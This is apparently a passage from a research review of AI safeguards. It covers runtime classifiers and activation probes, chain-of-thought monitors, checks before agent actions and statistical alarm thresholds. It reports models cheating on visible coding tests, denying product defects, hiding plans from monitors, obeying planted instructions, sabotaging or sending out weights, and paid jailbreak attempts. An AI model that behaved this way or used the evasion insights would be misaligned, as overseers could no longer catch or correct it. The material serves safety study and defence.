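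Developers can base a correction on behaviour that testers have observed. A correction is also much easier to revise, because a developer can change a steering vector or repeat a fine-tuning run without pretraining again, whereas a subject that the filter missed stays in the model permanently. However, it is hard to check that a correction has worked, because the experiments above show that a corrected model can pass the tests that exposed the fault and still have the fault.

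*Pristine Models* (2026), a study of image generators, found that keeping restricted concepts out during pretraining reduced the model's accuracy on them to 0% and preserved permitted concepts better than the best unlearning method did. But new restrictions can arise after a model is finished, so the study recommends prevention for concepts known before training and unlearning for the rest.

How much a developer can rely on correction also depends on who holds the weights. Outsiders can sometimes fine-tune closed models too, as Dubiński and colleagues did with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and this may undo a correction. But the developer can restrict the service, add output classifiers or withdraw the model. None of this is possible once the weights are public, so the lasting ignorance produced by filtering training data is more useful in open models. Filtering can help in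 closed models too. Since a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep sensitive biology out of the weights and supply it from a database only to trusted users.

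## What can safety checks on a running model prevent?

A developer who keeps a model's weights private also controls the computers it runs on, and can check what passes between the model and its users. The developer can do this before the model answers, while it writes, before it carries out an action such as a payment, and afterwards in logs. Later checks can use more evidence, but some of the harm may already have happened.

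| Where the check happens | Harm it can still stop | Delay | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | All harm from the answer | Every request waits | Refuses a harmless request |
| While the model writes | Whatever the user has not yet seen | Little, if the check keeps pace | Cuts off a harmless answer |
| Before an action | All harm from that action | Every checked action waits | Stops or postpones legitimate work |
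| In logs afterwards | Repeats, and damage that someone can undo | None | Takes up a reviewer's time |

### Reasoning before the answer

A chat model that starts answering immediately doesn't first assess whether it should answer. In *SAFER*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short safety judgement first, a method they had introduced in *ERPO* (2025). The model writes an initial assessment of the request, compares it with a written rule, and then confirms or corrects the assessment. The rules come from the usage policies of Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and cover 14 types of risk.

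Another language model wrote the example judgements for training. Some examples began with part of an unsafe answer, so the model also learned to reconsider after starting one. A second round of training favoured correct judgements, helpful answers, and brief reasoning when the request was harmless. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

| Test | Original model | With SAFER |
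|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on HarmBench | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| Harmful answers on HarmBench under one standard attack | 57.5% | 7.5% |
| Harmful answers about hazardous chemistry | 37.2% | 1.9% |
| Harmful answers about toxic molecules and proteins | 97.6% | 44.4% |
| Suitable answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous | 88.5% | 97.0% |

Safety training often makes a model refuse more harmless questions, but this model refused fewer. Its result on toxic molecules was weak because a model can't flag a danger it doesn't recognise. Feng and colleagues conclude that such questions require specialist knowledge as well as reasoning.

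Writing a judgement does not by itself protect a model. After the first round of training, the model gave harmful chemistry answers 10% of the time if the example judgements had cited the rules, and 72% of the time if they had not. When the researchers left out the safety examples, it gave harmful answers 90% of the time, far more often than the original model.

The judgement takes about 54 to 61 tokens on ordinary questions and 230 to 280 on harmful ones. At 50 tokens per second, an ordinary user would wait about one extra second and someone with a harmful request about five. Feng and colleagues accept that this delay matters for a busy service. The same network also writes both the judgement and the answer, so one fault can spoil both.

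### Checking the answer while the model writes it

A separate classifier avoids that weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage system Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the activations the model has already computed. It scores each new token, and a positive score means harm is more likely than not. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the request and the answer so far. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. The probe's threshold can be low because a flag only triggers this second check. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to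 the second classifier.

Probes require little computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations, some 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is harder, because each training label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate that opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger a refusal. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −1, the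 average is about −0.4.

Roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract weapons information succeeded against the probe alone, and fewer succeeded against the probe combined with a classifier. Recorded attempts cannot adapt to a new defence, so Anthropic also paid people to attack each version of the system. An attack counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

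| System | Computation, relative to the first row | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | User requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

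The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in security. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and would have produced one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The last two systems are statistically indistinguishable on this measure. Experts outside the paid programme also found attacks on the third system that worked across all the test questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

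The percentages in the second column compare the classifiers with each other, not with the model they protect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on the preceding generation, reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. If that figure also applies to the first row, the newest system adds a little under 1%. The older paper also found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals in its sample of 5,000 conversations.

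In December 2025, the newest system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anyone, and it would have refused one request in 2,000. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of all requests would have been wrongly refused. But the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist may be stopped far more often than average.

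A check that runs while the model is writing can also flag an answer after the user has already seen some harmful text. In the test on recorded attempts, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, which they note may make the defence look better than it is. A developer could hold back each answer until it is complete, but at 50 tokens per second the user would wait 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer.

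### A good detector may be a useless control

When Anthropic's probe detects danger, the system stops the answer. A system could instead try to push the model back toward safe behaviour, using the probe's direction in the activations. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether directions that work well for detecting a property also work well for changing it.

Xun examined six Pythia models, open language models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000 of training. Xun used four kinds of task, all narrow tests of which answer token the model prefers. For each combination of model, checkpoint and task, Xun trained a probe to read the target property from the activations. Xun measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect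 probe.

The probes scored at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onward. The models' answers contained far less of this information at first. In the largest model, the same measure applied to the answers rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training. A probe could therefore detect the information long before it had much effect on the model's answers.

To test control, Xun added the probe's direction to the activations, as in inference-time steering, and measured the change in the answer score (the output logit of the correct token minus the highest logit of any other). Random directions of the same length served as a comparison. The result for each model and checkpoint was

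z = (e − μ)/σ,

where e is the average effect of the probe's direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of the random directions. A value between −2 and 2 counted as no effect.

Steering had no effect in 43 of the 48 cases. It made the answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one, the largest model at step 8,000. That improvement was gone by step 16,000. If z varied like ordinary noise, about two of the 48 cases would fall outside the range by chance, so the single improvement is weak evidence that steering works. The four declines are harder to attribute to chance because they occurred so close together. Stronger steering did not help, as the effect was the same at every strength Xun tried.

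The activations did come to express the property more strongly, by a factor of 57 in the largest model, but the later layers hardly responded to changes along that direction. A direction that helps detect a property may therefore be of little use for controlling it.

The experiment could have missed small effects in the two largest models, where the method's background noise was greater than the largest steering effect in the whole experiment. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2 gave results in the same direction, which counted as weak evidence under rules Xun had set in advance. The experiment also does not rule out steering in general, since persona vectors do change the behaviour of finished models. Developers choose the layer for a persona vector by its effect on behaviour, whereas Xun used the directions that gave the best readings.

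A developer therefore has to test the action separately from the probe, as with the alarms on training runs. If a probe is almost perfectly accurate, the developer has good reason to stop an answer it flags or run a second classifier, but the probe's accuracy is no evidence that steering will work.

### Training a model so that monitors work better

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning contains those signs, and some kinds of training remove them. Models may leave out important steps when developers reward short reasoning, and may learn to hide their plans when developers penalise whatever the monitor flags.

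Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage to make the reasoning more informative about what follows it. For each request x, the model writes n chains of thought, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for the i-th pair is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the bracket equals log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four chains, the bracket is zero, because the reasoning tells a reader nothing about which output will come.

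The method gives no extra reward to the most informative quarter of the chains, so training concentrates on the rest. It also penalises changes to the outputs that follow a given chain, which discourages the model from using ordinary words as a private code. The training does not use examples of bad behaviour or a monitor's classifications, so it does not teach the model how to evade a particular monitor.

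The researchers tried this on two models with hidden faults. One wrote programs that cheated on visible tests, and the other, a customer-support assistant, denied that products had defects. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the fault | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
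| Faulty answers that the monitor missed, as a share of all answers | 85% | 17% | 34% | 1.7% |

The support figures cover only conversations about defective products. False alarms on the coding model's honest answers rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest answers. Longer reasoning does not explain the gain, because the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating when the researchers rewarded length alone until the reasoning was about as long.

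Much of the benefit came from better behaviour. The coding model's share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because it began to write the kind of reasoning that had previously led to correct programs. The training stage both prevented some failures and made the rest easier to catch.

It also helped activation probes in a model that had no concealed fault. On HarmBench, a probe predicted from unfinished reasoning whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. Balanced accuracy rose by three and five percentage points on two other safety tests.

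Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains persist after further training or hold up against a model that tries to evade its monitor. They also point out that recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and this type of monitor cannot read unwritten reasoning.

### Before an action or in a log the next day

A check on a model's words may miss the danger in its actions. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot told to drive to a pallet. The instruction would pass a text filter. The robot moves at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 m to stop, including the distance it travels while reacting and a margin of 0.2 m. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m reliably clear, a check on the action should not allow this speed. At 1 m/s the robot would need 0.76 m, so slowing down might be enough for the moment. The paper lists five possible decisions: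 authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or ask a human.

Like a safety filter in control theory, this check depends on accurate information. If an outdated map shows two metres of free space, the check approves the action and the robot hits the pallet. Because the system keeps running with no sign of a fault, Or calls this a silent failure.

A log would show the collision the next day. When people can undo the damage, reviewing the log gives the same protection as checking the running model, but more slowly. Suppose an agent introduces a software fault that costs $100 an hour until someone removes it. A review after one hour limits the loss to $100, and one after 24 hours limits it to $2,400. More accurate reviews also reduce the loss.

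Log review, however prompt, cannot prevent the loss from an action that cannot be undone. If an agent sends a copy of secret weights to an outsider, a review an hour later is as useless for getting them back as a review the next day. Even a reviewer who never misses anything can only prevent a repeat, so preventing the first loss requires a check before the action.

Checking every action in advance would be slow. For an agent that takes 500 actions, a two-second check before each adds almost 17 minutes. If only five of the actions are irreversible, checking just those adds ten seconds, but someone has to identify them beforehand. Reviewers can check the other actions afterward in logs, using slower and more capable models. They can also look for patterns, such as a model deliberately working below its ability, across many actions that each seem harmless.

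Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately when it considers the company's internal use of its models. It also distinguishes monitoring after an action from measures that block the action, such as isolated computing environments, reviews of code changes, and classifiers.

### An outside review of Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's Risk Report concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of this claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit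 to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models.

They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

That doubt affects how much anyone can learn when a monitor finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if the monitor would catch 90% of such models, but only to about 7% if it would catch 30%. Limited capabilities protect people only until the developer builds a more capable model. The safeguards would then have to prevent harm that the earlier model was incapable of causing, and they have not yet been shown to do that.

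Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR had much more non-public data for a second review in November, which covered the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

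## How should the threshold that triggers an intervention be set?

Someone has to decide how high a monitor's score must be to trigger an intervention. A lower threshold lets fewer failures through but wastes more effort on false alarms. An engineer who knows how much harm each kind of mistake does can calculate the best threshold.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Let p be the probability that a failure is coming and L the loss it would cause. Let C be the cost of intervening and e the share of failures that the intervention prevents. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Intervening costs C for certain, plus p(1 − e)L for the failures it does not prevent. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

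p > C/(eL).

When e = 1, this is the cost-loss rule from weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a forecasting model, traces that rule to work from 1952 and 1977. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) derives an equivalent rule for protection that is only partly effective.

Suppose an engineer divides training into windows of a few steps each, and 1 window in 1,000 comes just before a failure. A detector raises an alarm in 95% of those windows and in 1% of the normal ones. Out of 100,000 windows, it raises 95 alarms in the 100 that come before a failure and 999 in the 99,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, come before a failure.

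Whether the engineer should act on such alarms depends on how many training steps a failure wastes, how many an intervention takes, and how often interventions work. If a failure wastes 4,000 steps and an intervention takes 250 and always works, the cut-off for intervening is a failure probability of 250/4,000, or 6.25%. The engineer should then act on the alarms, even though nine in ten are false, because the 1,094 interventions take 273,500 steps and save 380,000. If the intervention prevents only half of the failures, or if a failure wastes only 2,000 steps, the cut-off rises to 12.5%. The same interventions then save only 190,000 steps, which is fewer than they take, so the engineer should ignore the detector.

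*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) evaluates a warning system by comparing it with a perfect forecast and with the better of two fixed policies, always acting and never acting. In the example with e = 1, never acting loses 400,000 steps, always acting loses 25 million, and a perfect forecast would lose 25,000. The detector loses 293,500, including those lost to the five failures it misses. This is 28% of the reduction that a perfect forecast would achieve relative to never acting.

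The 8.7% is an average over strong and weak alarms. The best threshold is the one at which the weakest alarm has a 6.25% chance of being real. Some of the current alarms may fall below that, so the engineer might save more by raising the threshold, even though acting on every alarm is already worthwhile.

Some false alarms cause losses beyond the intervention itself. In a business process, for example, an unnecessary intervention can lose a customer. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this by adding a penalty K for each false alarm, which changes the cut-off to (C + K)/(eL + K). In the training example, a K of 100 steps raises the cut-off from 6.25% to 8.5%, so intervening would barely be worthwhile.

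e depends on timing. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) models the chance that detection and repair finish before the harm occurs. If a fix takes 50 steps and half of the failures arrive within 50 steps of the alarm, e cannot exceed 0.5. The engineer can trigger the intervention earlier, as Borquez did by enlarging the robot car's doomed set, but early signs are usually weaker, so p is lower.

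In one of Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues' examples, the longer the Dutch unemployment benefits agency waits to investigate a suspicious case, the more money it pays out and may never recover. Yet in tests on records of real processes, a short delay before raising the alarm reduced the net cost because it filtered out brief jumps in the predicted risk. Changing the threshold as a case progressed also helped.

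### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

Each threshold gives one detection rate and one false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. In the training example, the best point is where the curve has a slope of about 67. Up to that point, lowering the threshold is worthwhile, because each additional false alarm per 10,000 normal windows raises the detection rate by at least 0.67 percentage points. That point is usually at the far left of the curve, which contributes little to the area.

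An engineer who cannot estimate the costs can use the Neyman-Pearson approach, which sets a limit α on the false-alarm rate and maximizes the detection rate within that limit. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes that a cost-based threshold gives no such control over false alarms.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) warns that if the threshold is set at the score that 5% of a normal sample exceeds, the true rate is still likely to be well above the 5% limit, because the sample may happen to contain few high scores. A safer threshold is the highest score among n normal cases. The chance that all n fall within the lowest 95% of possible scores is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n reaches 59. For a 1% limit, n must be at least 299. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives an example with only 31 cases of mesothelioma,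 a rare cancer, which is too few for any threshold to guarantee with 95% confidence that a test will miss at most 5% of cases.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether activation probes with a high AUROC still work under such limits. Gao set each threshold on separate data to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The monitors in the first two rows of the table also used the text.

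| What the monitor had to predict | AUROC | Cases detected | False alarms in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in its data | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 0% |
| Whether a web agent will fail at its task | 0.874 | no valid threshold | – |

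In the third row, the probe ranked individual attempts well, but none of the unsafe ones scored above the threshold. In the fourth row, Gao had only 23 independent normal cases for calibration, too few even for a 10% limit. The planted-instruction test had two fewer positive cases than planned and used only one type of attack, so these results do not show how often probes fail in general.

Gao also found that a monitor's detection rate at a fixed false-alarm limit can improve even as its AUROC falls. When Gao trained the refusal monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at a 10% false-alarm limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit made detection worse.

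A developer who wants to interrupt at most 5% of harmless tasks must also set the threshold using the false alarm rate per task rather than per check. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, a harmless task with 10 checks has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 checks, the chance is 64%.

A strict limit on false alarms can prevent a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested warnings for language-model agents, and 25 of its 48 monitors raised no alerts under a 10% limit. These monitors sorted situations into a few risk levels, and successful tasks reached the highest level so often that alerting even at that level would have exceeded the limit.

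### Adding up weak signs

A threshold on a single reading can miss a small but lasting change. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive readings. Let f₀ be the probability density of a reading x in normal operation and f₁ its density after a change. The running total is

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ))),

and the alarm sounds when W exceeds a threshold h. Readings that look normal pull W down, but never below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay the next alarm.

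Suppose a signal normally averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its average rises to 1 before a failure. For a reading x, the logarithm then equals x − 0.5. Successive readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.8 take W to 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.6. None of these readings is remarkable alone, so they would not trigger the z-score rule in *K2-Horizon*, which starts counting a spike only when a single loss is extreme.

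Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of eʰ steps on the average time to a false alarm, which is 148 steps with h = 5 and about 22,000 with h = 10. After the change, W rises by 0.5 per step on average, so detection takes about 10 steps with h = 5 and 20 with h = 10. Doubling the delay therefore squares the guaranteed time between false alarms. Faint changes take longer to detect (*Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, 2015). If the average rises only to 0.5, W gains 0.125 per step, so detection with h = 10 takes about 80 steps.

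No procedure has the shortest delay for every possible change time. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts how the statistician Gary Lorden proposed judging procedures by their worst-case delay and proved the first optimality result under that standard. CUSUM's main weakness for neural networks is that it requires f₁, the behaviour of the signal before a failure, which developers seldom know in advance.

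### Calibrating on normal runs

Conformal calibration needs no model of the signal and no examples of failure. The engineer records the highest score in each of n runs that ended well. For a false-alarm limit α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95. A new normal run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and five of those places are above the threshold.

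If k is greater than n, no finite threshold qualifies. A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 runs and a 1% limit at least 99. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that with 50 engines and a 1% limit, a monitor for engine-maintenance data had an infinite threshold and never intervened.

These numbers are smaller than the 59 and 299 above because the guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. If the engineer sets the threshold at the highest score from 19 runs, there is still a 38% chance that the threshold's false-alarm rate is above 5%.

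The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old runs and the new one is equally likely. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) explains that the assumption holds if all the runs are independent draws from the same source, and fails if an adversary picks the new case after seeing the old ones. Successive steps within a run are usually too closely related to be exchangeable, so the engineer takes only the maximum from each run.

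A limit on false alarms also does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) deals with networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It tests each threshold against two limits, one on false alarms and one on failures without a timely alarm. Among the thresholds that meet both limits, it picks the one that catches the most failures early. If none does, it sets no threshold, and the operator learns that the monitor is not good enough.

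### Losses that nobody can estimate

*Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) shows how much a threshold can depend on assumed costs. Engineers should close the bridge at a lower estimated risk if they assign a high cost to deaths and rebuilding than if traffic disruption is the main cost. These costs vary by region, so the paper does not recommend using its threshold elsewhere.

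When the size of the loss, L, is uncertain, the most practical approach is to calculate the threshold for a range of losses. Suppose an intervention costs $10,000 and always works, and the loss could be anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion. The threshold is then between 1% and 0.001%. If the estimated risk is 3%, acting is right across the whole range, so the developer doesn't need to settle on a value for L. If it is 0.1%, the decision depends on L, so a better estimate of L is worth seeking.

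An average can also hide the losses that matter most. Suppose a failure wastes 1,000 steps nine times out of ten and 100,000 steps otherwise. The average is 10,900 steps, which gives a cut-off of 2.3% if C is 250 and e is 1. For a developer who cares mainly about the worst tenth of failures, the cut-off is 0.25%. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) proves that the two approaches give the same cut-off only when the ratio of costs is the same in the worst cases as on average.

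If L has no upper limit, the cut-off falls to zero and the formula leads to constant intervention. This problem is most serious for thresholds on dangerous capabilities, where the loss could be an unprecedented catastrophe. Developers can set a false-alarm limit without specifying L, but the limit still implies a value for it. In the training example, choosing a point on the ROC curve with a slope of 10 makes sense only if preventing a failure saves about 25,000 steps. Developers can calculate this implied loss and judge whether it is plausible.

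### Too few failures to calibrate on

If each independent trial fails with probability r, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, so n trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require this calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

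Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses how much a clean test record shows about an AI model's safety. AdvBench, a common safety test, has 520 harmful prompts. A model that answers none of them could still have a failure rate of 0.57% on similar prompts. If a developer thinks before testing that failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%.

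The trials also have to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that one result reported by OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, which cannot simply be treated as independent trials. It adds that a 0% failure rate reported without the number of trials may have been rounded, so it does not establish that there were no failures.

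A test that separates safe from unsafe models more sharply needs fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure of this attack is as much evidence of safety as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models gives no evidence, however high its success rate.

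Developers can also extrapolate from test results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, fits a line through the ten riskiest, and extends it to the much larger number of questions expected in use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how to break a rare event into a chain of more common steps. If each of six steps has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a one-in-a-million chance, but a tester can measure each step with a few hundred samples. Both approaches can fail if the worst cases differ in kind from anything in the test.

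Researchers can create examples of training failures by introducing faults on purpose, as Xie and colleagues did. A threshold chosen using these examples may suit only the faults the researchers thought of.

### A normal range that moves

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) monitored simulated robots by measuring how much their planned movements changed when someone reworded the instruction. They set a threshold that 10% of readings should exceed. When they applied it to another set of tasks, 39% of readings exceeded it, because the planned movements normally differed about twice as much there.

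The same thing happened in Gao's test with planted instructions, where thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of a gap as large as the smaller one.

It is best to recalibrate on the new tasks. If there are too few new runs, the engineer can reweight the old ones. Suppose hard tasks made up 20% of the calibration runs but make up 40% of current runs. Each hard calibration run then gets a weight of 2, and each easy one gets a weight of 0.75. This works only if the engineer knows how the mixture has changed and the hard tasks themselves still look the same.

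An engineer can also compare each reading with recent ones, so that the threshold moves with the signal. But the threshold can then shift along with a slow decline, which is how the loss on Or's probe could rise slowly without any rejection. A second, fixed limit would detect this kind of decline.

### A signal that separates from the failure

Developers monitor signals as proxies for the failure they want to prevent, but these signals do not always track the failure. In *MUSEC* (2026), Liu, Wang and Luo trained a 613-million-weight model using Muon, with and without QK-Clip. The clip partly limited the growth of the query and key weights, but other weights in the attention and feed-forward layers stayed abnormally large, and the loss kept oscillating. An engineer who monitored only the attention logits could have concluded that the clip had solved the problem.

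The same reading can also have opposite causes. Karlov and Kravatskiy found that their dimension estimate, applied to the weight norm of image classifiers, fell both when they froze the early layers and when they set half the weights to zero. Freezing concentrated the updates in fewer directions, while removing weights spread them over more. Distinguishing the two cases required a separate measurement of the updates. The study of icy roads also found that critical slowing down, the general warning sign described earlier, did not appear consistently before ice formed.

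Kaur recommends the standard that medicine uses for substitute measures. A blood test can replace survival as the outcome of a trial only if it predicts survival in the patients concerned. For a training monitor, this means checking the signal against actual failures in runs of a similar size and design, and adding a second signal that would change if the first failed to detect a problem.

### Signals that become training targets

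If developers train a network to lower its warning signal, the signal may fall without any improvement in safety. Li and colleagues describe how this could happen with their robots. Developers could train a robot to move the same way however someone words an instruction. But a robot that ignores language would also do this, and its monitor would give no warning while the robot did the wrong task.

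They responded with a check that the training did not optimise for. They gave the robot the instruction for a different task in the same scene, which should make a robot that follows its instructions fail at the original task. After they trained one model on reworded instructions, rewording no longer lowered its success rate, while it lowered a comparison model's by 32 percentage points. The wrong-instruction check showed that the trained model depended on its instructions as much as before.

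A developer can apply the same precaution to chain-of-thought monitors by keeping at least one out of training and using it only for evaluation. The developer should not keep retraining until a model passes that monitor, because choosing among models by the monitor's score gradually makes it a training target too.

### More alarms than people can handle

*HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that look for made-up citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations are made up, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are genuine citations. Some other models caught at least 89% of the made-up citations, but under 3% of the citations they flagged were made up. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), also using a 2% base rate, reports 12.2 false alerts for every true one from a detector with an AUROC of 0.879.

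People who see mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) calls alarm fatigue. The cost rule can include this effect. Suppose reviewers in the training example still spend 250 steps on every alarm but now overlook a third of the real failures. Then e falls from 1 to 0.67, and the cut-off rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. The detector is no longer worth using, because only 8.7% of its alarms are real.

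*Socio-meteorology* (2021) models how false flood warnings affect people's readiness, so it evaluates a warning system on more than the accuracy of its forecasts. It simulates 1,000 years and compares total losses with and without the system.

A second check can reduce the load, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. Suppose it passes 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the detector's. About 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half of the alarms that reach a reviewer are real. However, the second check also rejects nine or ten real alarms, so those failures are missed. If the two checks make the same mistakes, the second one removes far fewer false alarms.

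### Interventions that hide whether they were needed

If an engineer acts on every alarm, nobody can tell from the records which ones were false or use them to update the estimate that 8.7% of alarms are real.

Acting on a signal can also change how often it exceeds the threshold. In one version of Li and colleagues' system, the robot stopped to look again more often when disagreement was high, so it took more readings in the situations that caused alarms. A threshold meant to flag 10% of readings flagged 15.6% when the monitor only observed and 33.3% when the robot acted on the signal.

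The safest way to measure a monitor is therefore to run it in shadow mode, where it records alarms but triggers nothing. Once it is in use, a developer can keep measuring it by ignoring a random tenth of the alarms. In the training example, that is about 109 alarms, of which nine or ten would be followed by a failure. Ignoring them would give up about 10,650 steps, a tenth of the detector's net saving. The estimated share of alarms followed by a failure would still have a range of about 5% to 15%, so the developer would need more alarms to be sure the true share is above the 6.25% cut-off.

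Nobody should ignore alarms at random when the failure could kill people or cannot be undone. The best substitute is to replay the situation in a simulator or a small copy of the run. This helps only to the extent that the replay behaves like the original.

### When the exact value hardly matters

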